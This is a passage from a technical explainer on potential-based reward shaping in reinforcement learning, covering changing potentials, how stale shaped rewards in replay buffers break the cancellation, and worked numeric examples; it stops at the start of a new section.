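# Stale and Inconsistent Shaping Rewards in Replay Buffers and Asynchronous Learners

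## What are shaping rewards, and where do replay buffers and separate actors come in?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act by trial and error, with numerical rewards as its feedback. Reward shaping adds extra reward during training so that the program gets useful feedback before it has ever completed the task. The best-known safe method, potential-based reward shaping, dates from 1999 and relies on the extra rewards cancelling out, so that whatever is added along a path is also subtracted. The original proof assumes that a single fixed function generates all the extra rewards. Many newer systems change that function during training. They also train on stored experience, or on experience that other machines collected earlier, so one calculation can combine rewards from different versions of the function, and the cancellation may then fail.

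### States, actions and values

At each step the agent (the program that acts) is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and arrives in a next state s′. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The agent aims for a high return, which is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … over the steps to come. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 adds 0.9 to the return if it comes one step later and about 0.35 if it comes ten steps later.

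Most of what follows concerns Q(s,a), the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. An agent with the correct Q-values can act optimally by picking the action with the highest Q-value in each state. Only the differences between Q-values in the same state affect this choice, so subtracting 5 from all of them doesn't change which action is best.

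Q-learning, a standard algorithm, estimates these values from experience. After each transition it applies the update

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ],

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state and α, the learning rate, sets the size of the correction. The first two terms in the bracket form the target, a fresh estimate that combines the reward just received with the learner's own current opinion of the next state. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, list the conditions under which the estimates converge to the true values: the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, the rewards stay within bounds, and both exploration and the learning rate shrink to zero.

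The maximum in the target picks out the value of the best next action, regardless of which action the agent actually took next. The agent can therefore learn about the best policy from data collected by an older or more random one. This is called off-policy learning, and without it the stored experience described below would be much less useful.

### The shaping formula and why it cancels

Rewards in many tasks are sparse. A robot arm may get 1 for opening a drawer and 0 for everything else, so it has nothing to learn from until it opens the drawer by luck. The obvious remedy is to reward progress as well, which is called shaping, but early attempts went wrong. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, recounts a well-known failure from 1998, in which an agent in a bicycle task learned to ride in circles and kept collecting the progress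 reward without reaching the goal. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) says that shaping in that period had unpredictable and negative effects on the optimal policy.

Ng, Harada and Russell found the fix in 1999. The designer assigns each state a potential Φ(s), a number that expresses a guess at how promising the state is. Each transition then earns the task reward plus a shaping term

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

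Moving to a more promising state usually earns a bonus, and moving back brings a penalty of about the same size. The departure term, Φ(s), is the potential of the state the agent leaves, and the arrival term, Φ(s′), is the potential of the state it enters. The shaped reward is r + F.

Take a path through states A, B and C that then ends, with potentials 2, 5 and 3 and a potential of 0 for the end. With γ = 0.9 the shaping terms are 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5, then 0.9 × 3 − 5 = −2.3, then 0 − 3 = −3. The return discounts the second by 0.9 and the third by 0.81, which gives 2.5 − 2.07 − 2.43 = −2. That is minus the potential of A, and the potentials of B and C have dropped out. They drop out because each state along the way appears twice, first as an arrival term with a plus sign and then, one step later, as a departure term with a minus sign and the same discount. This is telescoping. For a path of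 N steps the sum of the discounted shaping terms is

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

If the path is infinite and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero, leaving −Φ(s₀). In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) compare this to a conservative force in physics, where the energy needed for a journey depends only on its endpoints.

Now start the sum at a state s, just as the agent chooses an action. Every path from there, whatever the first action, picks up the same −Φ(s). Averaging over chance events does not alter a constant, so

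Q_shaped(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s).

The values of all actions in a state shift by the same amount, so their order does not change. The shaped task therefore has exactly the same optimal policies as the original, a property called policy invariance. This holds however bad the guess behind the potential Φ is, although a bad guess can waste a lot of training time.

The 1999 paper also contains a converse. In Bahrpeyma's more careful version, among shaping terms that depend only on the transition, the potential-based form is the only one that preserves optimal policies *without any assumptions* about the environment's transitions and rewards, apart from positive rescalings and constant shifts of the reward. This does not mean that all useful shaping must be potential-based, as readers sometimes assume. A shaping term of another form will change the best policy in some environment, but may do no harm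 in the one at hand. Jenner and colleagues proved that the converse still holds when the designer knows that certain transitions are impossible, provided that wherever a state has two possible successors, different actions could lead to them. If the shaping terms in a system no longer cancel as they should, the guarantee is lost, but whether the learned policy changes depends on the specific values involved.

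### Why the end of an episode needs potential zero

Many tasks have episodes that end, so the leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) does not shrink to zero. The agent doesn't control the starting state, but its actions usually affect the final state, so a potential on the final state acts as an extra reward for ending there.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states. The first has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with potential 0, the shaped rewards for entering them are 1000γ and 100 + 10γ respectively. The worse state therefore gets the larger shaped reward whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1, and practically every real system uses a γ well above that.

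The remedy is to set the potential to zero at the state where an episode ends, so that the last transition subtracts whatever potential the agent had built up. Grześ also applies this rule to episodes that stop at a time limit, and adds that a state that ends one episode can keep its ordinary potential when it appears in the middle of another. A program that computes shaping terms therefore needs to know whether each transition ended its episode, as well as which state it led to.

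### A one-state example

A small invented environment is enough to show the guarantee and, later, most of the ways to lose it. It has one state, s, and γ = 0.9. The agent can "finish", which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, or "cut short", which gives 0.8 and also ends the episode. It can also "wait", which gives 0 and leaves it in s to choose again.

Finishing is worth 1 and cutting short is worth 0.8. Waiting is worth 0.9, because the agent can finish one step later and discounting reduces the value by a tenth. The right policy is to finish at once, which is worth 0.1 more than waiting, and waiting is worth 0.1 more than cutting short.

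If s has a potential of 5 and the end of the episode has a potential of 0, the two actions that end the episode each have a shaping term of 0 − 5 = −5. Waiting keeps the agent in s, so its shaping term is 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5.

| Action | Task reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward | True value | Shaped value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish | 1 | −5 | −4 | 1 | −4 |
| Wait | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.9 | −4.1 |
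| Cut short | 0.8 | −5 | −4.2 | 0.8 | −4.2 |

Finishing immediately has a higher shaped return than waiting, even though its immediate shaped reward is much lower (−4 against −0.5). An agent that waits is still in s, so it will still lose the potential of s when it finishes. If it waits one step and then finishes, its shaped return is −0.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = −4.1, just below the −4 for finishing immediately. If it waits forever, it receives −0.5 at every step, so its true return of 0 becomes a shaped return of −0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = −5.

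The same result holds for any potential p, not just 5. The shaped value of finishing is 1 − p, that of cutting short is 0.8 − p, and that of waiting is (0.9p − p) + 0.9(1 − p) = 0.9 − p. Using a single potential, positive or negative, subtracts p from all three values and leaves the margins of 0.1 unchanged. The margins stay the same only because the p in the shaping term for waiting equals the p subtracted when the agent later leaves.

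### A fixed potential is a head start

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that, for Q-learning with a table of values, it has the same effect as changing the table's starting values. Suppose two learners receive the same experiences. The first starts from some initial table and receives shaping terms. The second receives no shaping, but its table starts higher by Φ(s) in every state s. Both make identical corrections at every update, because the potentials of s and s′ enter with the same signs and the same discount, through the reward in the first learner and through the starting values in the second. The two tables therefore always differ by Φ(s).

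That offset is the same for every action in a state, so the learners also behave identically under any action-selection rule that depends only on differences between Q-values. Wiewiora notes that nearly all the common rules qualify, including greedy, ε-greedy (mostly the best action, occasionally a random one) and soft-max. Bahrpeyma warns against extending the equivalence to neural networks, where changing one state's value also changes the values of others.

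A fixed potential therefore acts as an initial estimate of value, which experience then corrects. This estimate can greatly affect how quickly a learner converges. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) gave a learner on a 25-by-25 grid the ideal potential, the true optimal value of each state. With initial Q-values of 0, it converged quickly. With initial values of −1 or 1, it had not converged after 100,000 training steps. The optimal policy was the same in every case, but the theorem does not cover how long a learner takes to find it.

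### Replay buffers

A replay buffer stores past transitions. After each step, the program saves the state, the action, the reward, the next state and whether the episode ended. The learner draws a random batch of these records, applies its update to each and leaves them in the buffer for reuse. When the buffer is full, new records replace the oldest ones.

The main reason to store and reuse transitions is that neural networks need many training examples, and steps in the environment often take the most resources to produce. Drawing stored transitions at random also helps keep training stable, because consecutive steps look much alike, and a network that trains on long runs of near-identical examples tends to lose what it learned elsewhere. The drawback is that some of the data is old. If a buffer holds a million transitions and takes in one new transition per update, its oldest record is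 a million updates old.

Telescoping is a fact about whole paths, and a buffer deals out single transitions in no particular order, so it may seem odd that shaping works with replay at all. It works because the other half of the cancellation sits in the critic, the learned estimate of future reward. Once the critic has learned the shaped values, its estimate for the next state already contains −Φ(s′). Put that into the target:

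r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[max Q(s′,a′) − Φ(s′)] = r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Φ(s).

The arrival term in the reward cancels the −Φ(s′) in the critic's estimate, which leaves the correct shaped target. The critic learned that −Φ(s′) from the departure terms of other records, so two records that the program wrote at quite different times must contain the same potential for the same state.

If the potential is fixed, the learner gets the same shaped reward whether the buffer stores the finished shaped reward or stores only the task reward and the shaping term is added when the learner draws the record.

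### Actors and learners

Large training runs usually split the work between processes. Actors run copies of the environment, choose actions and collect transitions. A learner receives the transitions, often through a replay buffer, updates the networks and periodically sends the new parameters back to the actors. In an asynchronous system, the actors keep collecting while the learner trains, so each actor's copy of the policy is some number of updates old. Off-policy learning can cope with this because an action that an outdated policy chose is still valid evidence about what the action does.

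An actor can compute the shaping term when the transition occurs, or the learner can compute it when it receives the transition. If the potential is fixed, the choice is a matter of convenience, because every process uses the same potential function and gets the same value.

### Why the potential no longer stays fixed

Designers traditionally wrote the potential by hand, for instance as the distance to a goal. This takes expert knowledge of each new task, and there may be no obvious formula for a robot that sees through a camera. So researchers have turned to learning the potential. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) use a small vision language model (a model that handles both images and text) to compare pairs of camera images and pick the one closer to the goal. They then train a potential on these choices. Other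 methods, such as *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, use the agent's current value estimate as the potential.

Learned potentials tend to change during training, because the designer wants the guidance to improve as the agent reaches places that the earlier training data did not cover or as its value estimates improve. Potentials can also stay fixed, as in *World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which takes potentials for language agents from a frozen pretrained model, with fixed milestones for each task. When training does revise the potential, it produces a series of versions, Φ₀, Φ₁, Φ₂ and so on. The 1999 proof does not cover such a series, although Devlin and Kudenko showed that a suitable pairing of versions can extend the proof to this case.

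Suppose the potential of s in the one-state example rises from 5 to 6. The shaped reward for waiting changes from −0.5 to −0.6, and the one for finishing from −4 to −5. A buffer that stores already computed shaped rewards can now hold the old reward for one action and the new reward for the other, and both look like ordinary rewards.

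## What must match for the shaping terms to cancel when the potential changes?

With a fixed potential, the shaping terms add a state's potential when the agent enters the state and subtract the same number when the agent leaves. If training changes the potential in between, the two numbers can differ. Whether they still cancel depends on which version of the potential the program uses for each.

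### The belief that the potential had to settle first

Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, described an early way to learn a potential during training. Every state's potential starts at zero, and a subgoal's potential rises or falls when the designer's prior knowledge indicates that the path to it was helpful or harmful. Laud considered this safe as long as the potential converged, because the learner would then converge to an optimal policy. Laud argued that if the shaping function kept changing, the shaped task would be undefined and the learner might never find a good solution.

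A learner whose reward keeps changing may never finish learning. In three of the four systems with changing potentials that Devlin and Kudenko discuss, the potential was guaranteed to stabilise. The fourth, from 2008, had no such guarantee, but its agent still reached an optimal policy. Devlin and Kudenko's 2012 theorem explains how that was possible.

### The 2012 theorem

Devlin and Kudenko give the potential a second argument, time:

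F = γΦ(s′,t′) − Φ(s,t).

Here t is the time the agent arrived at s, and t′ is the time it arrived at s′. The departure term therefore uses the potential s had when the agent arrived there, even if the potential has since been revised. A program can evaluate a state's potential once, when the agent enters the state, and reuse that value when the agent leaves.

The proof is the telescoping argument for a fixed potential, with a time attached to each term. If the agent reaches s₁ at time t₁, the step into s₁ adds γΦ(s₁,t₁) to the discounted sum and the step out subtracts the same number. Only the starting potential remains, so

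Q_shaped(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s,t),

where t is the current time. The offset is again the same for every action in s. Nothing in the argument requires the potential to settle, or even to make sense.

As with a fixed potential, the potentials must stay bounded on endless paths, and the final potential must be zero in episodes that end. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Knowledge-Based, Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, 2013) derives the finite sum for a changing potential, in which the final state of an H-step episode leaves the term γᴴΦ(s_H,t_H).

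The shaped value of an action also depends on when the agent takes it. If Φ(s) rises from 5 to 6, the correct shaped values of all actions in s fall by 1. The best action does not change, but an ordinary table or network stores one value for each state and action, regardless of time, so it has to keep relearning these values as Φ changes.

### Why starting values can no longer replace the shaping

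Using a fixed potential has the same effect on Q-learning as raising the initial Q-values. Devlin and Kudenko show that this equivalence fails when the potential changes, and their calculation also shows how revising the potential affects a learner.

Take one learner that receives shaping terms and another that starts with the original potentials in its table. Both move from A to B, after a revision has raised the potential of B from 5 to 6. The shaped learner's reward contains the new value of B, while the other learner's table still contains the old one. With a learning rate α of 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the shaped learner's correction is larger by

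αγ[Φ_new(B) − Φ_old(B)] = 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.09.

The extra 0.09 goes only to the action that led from A to B. The other actions in A get nothing until the agent tries them, so the differences between action values no longer match in the two tables, and the learners may choose different actions. No choice of starting values can prevent this, because the designer doesn't know the later revisions when training begins. Resetting the table after each revision would discard what the learner had learned.

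For a single agent, Devlin and Kudenko expect the difference to be temporary, provided the standard conditions for convergence hold. For Q-learning, one of those conditions is that a given transition keeps the same average reward. A potential that eventually settles meets this condition in the end, and so does one that fluctuates around a fixed average, but one that keeps drifting does not, at least when the Q-table does not include time in the state. Laud was wrong that a shaped task with an ever-changing potential has no definition, because adding time to the state defines it. The proof does not show whether a particular learner can cope with such a task.

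### The general matching condition

The published proof covers one way of assigning versions of the potential to the shaping terms. Programs can assign them in many other ways, by design or by accident, and the same re-indexing step gives one identity that covers them all. The literature on changing potentials contains only special cases of this identity, so the full derivation follows.

Let a path have T steps, numbered from 0 to T−1. At step t the agent moves from s_t to s_{t+1}. Suppose the program uses version i_t of the potential for the departure term and version j_t for the arrival term:

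F_t = γΦ_{j_t}(s_{t+1}) − Φ_{i_t}(s_t).

Multiply each F_t by γᵗ and add them up. A state s_t in the middle of the path appears twice. The step into it contributes +γᵗΦ_{j_{t−1}}(s_t), and the step out of it contributes −γᵗΦ_{i_t}(s_t). The first state appears only as a departure and the last only as an arrival. Collecting the terms by state gives

Σ γᵗF_t = γᵀΦ_{j_{T−1}}(s_T) − Φ_{i_0}(s_0) + Σ γᵗ[Φ_{j_{t−1}}(s_t) − Φ_{i_t}(s_t)],

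where the sum on the left runs from t = 0 to T−1 and the sum on the right from t = 1 to T−1. The first two terms on the right are the usual boundary terms, and the remaining sum is the leftover. It vanishes on every path if, at each intermediate state, the potential that the program adds on arrival equals the potential that it subtracts on departure.

The shaping terms cancel when the potential's values match, even if they come from different versions. Two versions that assign a state the same value are interchangeable there, so a revision that changes only the far end of a maze does not affect a path that stays near the entrance. A non-zero leftover can also be harmless if it is the same for every path. Suppose a task never ends, and each revision raises all potentials by the same amount and at the same time on every path. Every path then collects the same leftover, and the best policy stays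 the same. In a task with episodes, the same uniform rise can change the best policy, because the potential at the end of an episode stays at zero and short paths collect less of the leftover than long ones.

The starting term, −Φ_{i_0}(s_0), preserves the ranking of actions in s_0 only if it is the same for every action the agent could take there. An agent that computes its rewards as it acts meets this requirement automatically, because the term is fixed before the agent chooses an action. Stored rewards may not meet it, because rewards for different actions in the same state may have been computed with different versions of the potential.

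Devlin and Kudenko note that the shaping term must also use the same discount factor γ as the learner's update. If a program computes shaping terms with a discount of 1 while its learner uses 0.9, an intermediate state with potential 5, reached after one step, adds 5 on arrival and subtracts 0.9 × 5 on departure. This leaves 0.5 even though the potential never changes. When an action lasts several time steps, Devlin discounts the arrival term by γ raised to that number of steps, as the learner's update does.

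### Two patterns that cancel, and one that does not

The simplest way to satisfy the condition is to use one version throughout, so that i_t and j_t equal the same constant at every step. The other standard way is the time-indexed pairing of the 2012 theorem, in which i_t = t and j_t = t+1. Each transition then mixes two versions, and the terms cancel along the path because the newer version in one transition is the older version in the next. The mix looks like a mistake only when a transition is inspected in isolation.

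A programmer working from the formula for a fixed potential might instead compute both terms at each step with the current potential, so that i_t = j_t = t. Each transition then looks like a proper shaping term, but the terms don't cancel across transitions, because the program adds Φ_{t−1}(s_t) when the agent arrives at s_t and subtracts Φ_t(s_t) when it leaves. The remainder is minus the discounted sum of the revisions to the potential at the states along the way.

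The path through A, B and C illustrates the difference with numbers. The potentials of A, B and C start at 2, 5 and 3, the end has potential 0, and γ = 0.9. Suppose each step brings a revision that raises every potential except the end's by 1. B's potential is then 5 before the first revision and 6 after it, while C's rises from 3 to 4 with the first revision and to 5 with the second.

| Transition | One version throughout | Time-indexed pairing | Both terms afresh at each step |
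|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 | 0.9 × 6 − 2 = 3.4 | 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 |
| B to C | 0.9 × 3 − 5 = −2.3 | 0.9 × 5 − 6 = −1.5 | 0.9 × 4 − 6 = −2.4 |
| C to end | 0 − 3 = −3 | 0 − 5 = −5 | 0 − 5 = −5 |
| Discounted sum | −2 | −2 | −3.71 |

The first two columns come to minus the potential of A, as they should. The last column falls short by 1.71, which is 0.9 × 1 for the revision at B plus 0.81 × 1 for the revision at C.

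Suppose the agent can also end the episode immediately from A. The shaping term for this option is 0 − 2 = −2 under all three methods, because it passes through no intermediate state. If the route through B and C has a task return that is higher by 1, it is the better choice, but under fresh computation it looks worse by 0.71. If the potentials fall by 1 at each step instead, the error has the opposite sign and gives the longer route an undeserved bonus of 1.71. An actor that receives a new potential in the middle of an episode can produce the same kind of error.

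Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, write out a decomposition that shows exactly what fresh computation omits. The time-indexed shaping term equals the one-version term plus γ times the latest revision at the arrival state:

γΦ_{t+1}(s′) − Φ_t(s) = [γΦ_t(s′) − Φ_t(s)] + γ[Φ_{t+1}(s′) − Φ_t(s′)].

In the example, the move from A to B earns 3.4 instead of 2.5. The extra 0.9 offsets the larger amount the agent will lose when it leaves B.

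### Potentials that depend on the action

Some designers define potentials over state-action pairs to express advice such as "turn right here". The shaped value of an action is then lower by Φ(s,a), which differs between actions. To recover the best policy, the agent has to add Φ(s,a) back before comparing actions. If the potential changes, the designer must also know which version to add back.

Harutyunyan and colleagues' method learns the potential alongside the main values, from whatever rewards an adviser gives, and uses successive estimates in the time-indexed pairing. They derived the offset for the start of the path, Φ₀(s,a), and wrongly concluded that a potential that starts at zero needs no correction. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* that this offset holds only for the first state and action. At any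 later time t, the offset is the current potential, Φ_t(s,a).

To test this, Behboudian and colleagues used a grid of four cells with a reward of 1 at the goal and an adviser who rewarded moves away from it. Over 50 runs, agents using the original method did not converge to the shortest route. Raising the initial rate of random exploration from 0.1 to 0.3 or 0.5 did not help. Agents that added back the current potential found the shortest route.

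With a good adviser, the corrected method learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Behboudian and colleagues attribute this to the agent adding back the latest potential while its learned values reflect rewards that contained earlier ones. The algebra was right for returns, but the learner's estimates lagged behind the changes in the potential. They then proposed a method that leaves the reward alone and biases the choice of actions instead, with a weight that shrinks to zero.

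A potential that depends only on the state needs no correction, because the offset is the same for all actions at a given time. The slip about Φ₀ and Φ_t therefore does not invalidate the 2012 theorem, whose formula already contains the current time.

### The maze experiment

Devlin and Kudenko tested their theorem with potentials that never converge. An agent had to navigate a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. Each step gave a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gave 100. An episode reset if the agent had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps. The agent used tabular Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.05 and γ = 1, and its share of random actions fell from 40% to zero over the first 500 episodes.

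One group of agents received no shaping. For the second group, the program drew a new random potential between 0 and 50 each time the agent entered a cell, and gave the agent a shaping reward equal to its difference from the potential drawn for the previous cell. For the third, it drew each potential between 0 and the cell's distance from the goal, so distant cells tended to have higher potentials and the shaping encouraged the agent to move away from the goal. Each run lasted 1,000 episodes, and the results are averages over 100 repeats.

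All three groups learned the 41-step route, although the shaped agents took longer. Devlin and Kudenko describe this as the first published case of a learner converging under a shaping function known never to converge. The result refutes the claim that the potential must always converge before the learner does.

As evidence about learned potentials, however, it is weak, because independent random draws average out to a fixed potential. Let m(s) be the average of the draws for cell s. The program draws each number without regard to the agent's next action, and the agent's table has no entry for the draw. Over many visits, Q-learning therefore averages over the draws, and the average shaping term for a move from s to s′ is

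γm(s′) − m(s).

This is ordinary shaping with the fixed potential m, plus noise. In the second group, m is 25 everywhere, so with γ = 1 the average shaping term is exactly zero. Those agents received no guidance, only random additions with an average size of about 17, against a task reward of −1 per step, which probably explains why they learned slowly. In the third group, m is half the distance to the goal, so on average shaping added 0.5 to the reward for a step away from the goal and subtracted 0.5 for a step toward it. This is a bad potential, but the 1999 theorem already covers it because it is fixed.

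The experiment cannot distinguish correct pairing from incorrect pairing. If the program had drawn a new number for each departure term instead of reusing the one from arrival, the terms would no longer cancel along any given path. But the departure draws would still average m(s), so the average shaping terms would be the same. The leftover in the general identity would be positive on some paths and negative on others, with an average of zero.

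A learned potential can instead drift in one direction. If a network's estimate for a state climbs from 5 to 5.1 to 5.2 during training, a mismatch pushes the return in the same direction every time. The 2012 theorem covers the effect of this drift on returns, provided the program pairs the versions correctly. The maze provides no evidence on how learners cope with the drift.

Devlin and Kudenko ran a second experiment with two agents. The first agent chooses between a safe branch, worth 5, and a risky one, worth 10 if the two agents then pick the same action and −10 if they don't. With several learners, the theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the game's Nash equilibria, the combinations of policies where no agent can gain by changing its policy alone, but it doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents reach. Over 100 repeats of 500 episodes, unshaped agents reached the outcome worth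 10 less than a tenth of the time. Agents with random potentials that kept changing reached it more often, and no group settled on the outcome worth −10.

The improvement has little to do with the changes in the potential. In Devlin's thesis, a *fixed* potential that encouraged the agents to mismatch also led to better results on average than one that encouraged them to match. The mismatch potential drew them into the risky branch, where they could discover the reward of 10.

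### What the theorem covers

Bahrpeyma restates the 2012 theorem with explicit assumptions. The discount factor is below 1, so this version does not strictly cover the maze, where γ = 1. Shaping leaves the environment's transitions and task rewards unchanged. Each potential must be available when it is used, with the older version applied to the state being left and the newer one to the state being entered. Either the potentials are bounded or, in episodic tasks, the final potential is fixed regardless of the last action, normally at zero. Under these assumptions, all policies have the same ranking in the shaped and original tasks from a given starting state.

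The ranking applies to a decision process that includes time. If the potential follows a preset schedule, adding the current version number to the state is enough. If it depends on a summary that changes in a regular way, such as visit counts, the state must also include that summary. The problem is harder when the potential depends on the learner's own parameters, as it does whenever the current value estimate serves as the potential. Bahrpeyma warns against claiming invariance for the original environment in that case, because the shaped process is well defined only over a state that includes the learner itself.

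The warning is compatible with the proof because the proof concerns the return of each path, while the warning concerns the value of each state. With correct pairing, the shaping terms along a path cancel regardless of what produced the potentials, so the path's shaped return still differs from its task return only by the starting potential. But when the potential changes, an environment state no longer has a fixed shaped value that a table or network could learn once and keep.

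Bahrpeyma also separates the theorem from the learning process. The theorem identifies the optimal policies but does not predict whether or how quickly a learner finds them. It covers rewards that a program generates as the agent acts, not rewards that a program recomputes later for stored transitions. It also does not cover neural networks that learn from their own estimates, where a changing reward shifts the training target.

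These limits are easy to overlook when citing the theorem. Müller and Kudenko, whose potential comes from a vision language model's preferences, cite it to justify improving the potential throughout training. But their algorithm recomputes all the shaping rewards in the replay buffer after each revision, and new transitions use the same version until the next one. The stored data therefore always follows the one-version pattern rather than the time-indexed pairing, and the 1999 theorem applies to each version separately. Neither theorem covers a critic that has learned its values under one version and continues training under the next.

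## What happens when old shaped rewards stay in the replay buffer?

The easiest way to combine shaping with a replay buffer is to add the shaping term to the task reward when a transition occurs and store only the sum. Müller and Kudenko do this in their system guided by a vision language model. Each record contains a state, an action, a next state and a shaped reward, with no separate entry for the task reward or the potentials. Their program recomputes these rewards after every revision of the potential function. Without this step, a program would keep training on stale shaped rewards, in which both potential terms come from an older version of the function. The error can be large because a revision could change a state's potential by almost as much as the full task reward. In Müller and Kudenko's system, the potential ranges from 0 to 0.9 and reaching the goal earns 1.

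### Why consistent records can conflict

Each stale record contains a valid shaping term for the version of the potential in use when the record was made. If the potential changes only between episodes, the terms also cancel along every episode in the buffer. But Q-learning estimates the value of each action in state s from a different set of records, rather than comparing whole episodes. Policy invariance requires these estimates to include the same −Φ(s), and the sets may contain different versions of Φ(s).

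Old data is usually harmless to an off-policy learner when the rewards come from one fixed task. *Convergence Results For Q-Learning With Experience Replay* (2021) proves that Q-learning with replay reaches the optimal policy, and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) states that experience from past policies introduces no bias. A shaped reward, however, includes a guess about two states, so the stored reward becomes out of date when that guess is revised.

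Other changing rewards cause the same problem. *Paused Agent Replay Refresh* (2022) reports that with novelty rewards, which are bonuses for reaching unfamiliar states, an old record can have a vastly different reward from an otherwise identical new one. *PEBBLE* (2021), a method that learns its whole reward from human feedback, recomputed every stored reward whenever that learned reward changed, because outdated rewards could make learning unstable.

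Bahrpeyma points out that storing the original potentials preserves the cancellation along the original path but gives the critic a moving target, because each training batch mixes many versions of the potential. Even if the potential stops changing and the buffer's contents stay fixed, so that the target settles, the learner can still converge to the wrong policy.

### What the learner fits

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, proved that Q-learning on a fixed buffer converges to the optimal values of a task defined by the buffer. In that task, the probability of moving from state s to s′ after action a is the share of the buffer's records of taking a in s that lead to s′.

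Their construction gives each transition a single reward. If several records of the same transition contain different rewards, each one pulls the estimate toward itself in proportion to how often the learner draws it, so the reward in the buffer's task becomes their average. Let w(v | s,a,s′) be the share of those draws that come from version v. The learner then fits the reward

r + E[γΦ_v(s′) − Φ_v(s) | s,a,s′],

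where the average runs over the versions v with weights w(v | s,a,s′). These weights are the version mix of the transition. A neural network that minimises squared error aims for the same average, but it also blends information from similar states and actions.

The literature on changing potentials does not say when this average is harmless, but the proof is short. Suppose every transition has the same mix, w(v). Define the average potential as Φ̄(s) = Σ w(v)Φ_v(s). Then

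Σ w(v)[γΦ_v(s′) − Φ_v(s)] = γΦ̄(s′) − Φ̄(s).

This is an ordinary shaping term with the single potential Φ̄. If every version assigns zero to the end of an episode, so does Φ̄. The 1999 theorem therefore applies, and the learned values are Q(s,a) − Φ̄(s), which keeps the actions in their correct order. The buffer can contain thousands of versions, all out of date, without biasing the final policy. Equal mixes are sufficient but not necessary, because only the potentials' values matter.

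If the mixes differ, pick any one potential Ψ as a reference, such as the current one. For a given transition, let D be the average stored potential of the state the agent leaves and A the average for the state it enters. The average stored reward is then

r + γΨ(s′) − Ψ(s) + γ[A − Ψ(s′)] − [D − Ψ(s)].

The shaping terms in Ψ are harmless, but the learner solves the original task with the error in the two brackets added to its reward.

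### How the agent comes to choose the wrong exit

In the one-state example, finishing earns 1, cutting short earns 0.8, and waiting earns nothing but lets the agent choose again. Suppose the replay buffer holds records of finishing from when Φ(s) was 0.5 and records of cutting short from when Φ(s) was 0.2. The stored rewards are then 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for finishing and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for cutting short, so the learner prefers cutting short even though finishing earns more.

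The table gives the values that Q-learning converges to under different version mixes, with γ = 0.9.

| Action | True value | All stored at 0.5 | All stored at 0.2 | Half of each, for every action | Finish at 0.5, others at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.5 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Cut short | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.6 |

With equal mixes, finishing scores 0.1 higher than waiting and 0.2 higher than cutting short, which is the correct order. When only the finish records come from the 0.5 version, the order reverses completely. Nothing in the buffer looks wrong, because correct shaping could have produced each stored reward.

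Real mixes are usually less extreme. Let f be the share of finish records that come from the 0.5 version, and c the corresponding share of cutting-short records. The learned value is then 0.8 − 0.3f for finishing and 0.6 − 0.3c for cutting short, so cutting short has the higher value when f − c exceeds 2/3. If the task rewards of the two exits were closer together, a smaller difference between f and c would reverse their order.

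### How a changing policy separates the versions

Suppose the learner samples the buffer uniformly. Let n_v(s) be the number of visits to s under version v, and π_v(a|s) the probability of choosing a there. The buffer then contains about n_v(s)π_v(a|s) records of that choice, which gives

w(v | s,a) = n_v(s)π_v(a|s) / Σ_u n_u(s)π_u(a|s).

The next state doesn't affect the mix of versions because the environment behaves the same way under every version. If the policy never changes, the action doesn't affect the mix either. If episodes also always start in the same way, every state has the same mix, apart from chance. A fixed random policy can therefore collect data under any number of potentials without biasing the learner.

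A learning agent changes its policy partly in response to the potential. If a revision to the potential makes one route more attractive, the buffer fills with records of that route with rewards from the new potential, while records of the abandoned route still contain rewards from the old one.

The mix of old and new shaping rewards can also differ between states. Suppose the agent can enter state B from A or from C, and B has only one action. Early in training the agent came through A, when B had a potential of 5. Later it came through C equally often, when B had a potential of 6. The potentials of A and C did not change. The records of leaving B contain both versions, so the critic's value for B includes their average, −5.5, or −4.95 after discounting by 0.9. The step from A adds only 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, while the step from C adds 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. Entering B therefore looks 0.45 worse than it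 should from A and 0.45 better than it should from C. If A has another action that is truly worth 0.3 less than going to B, the agent will choose that action instead.

### Less exploration means fewer corrections

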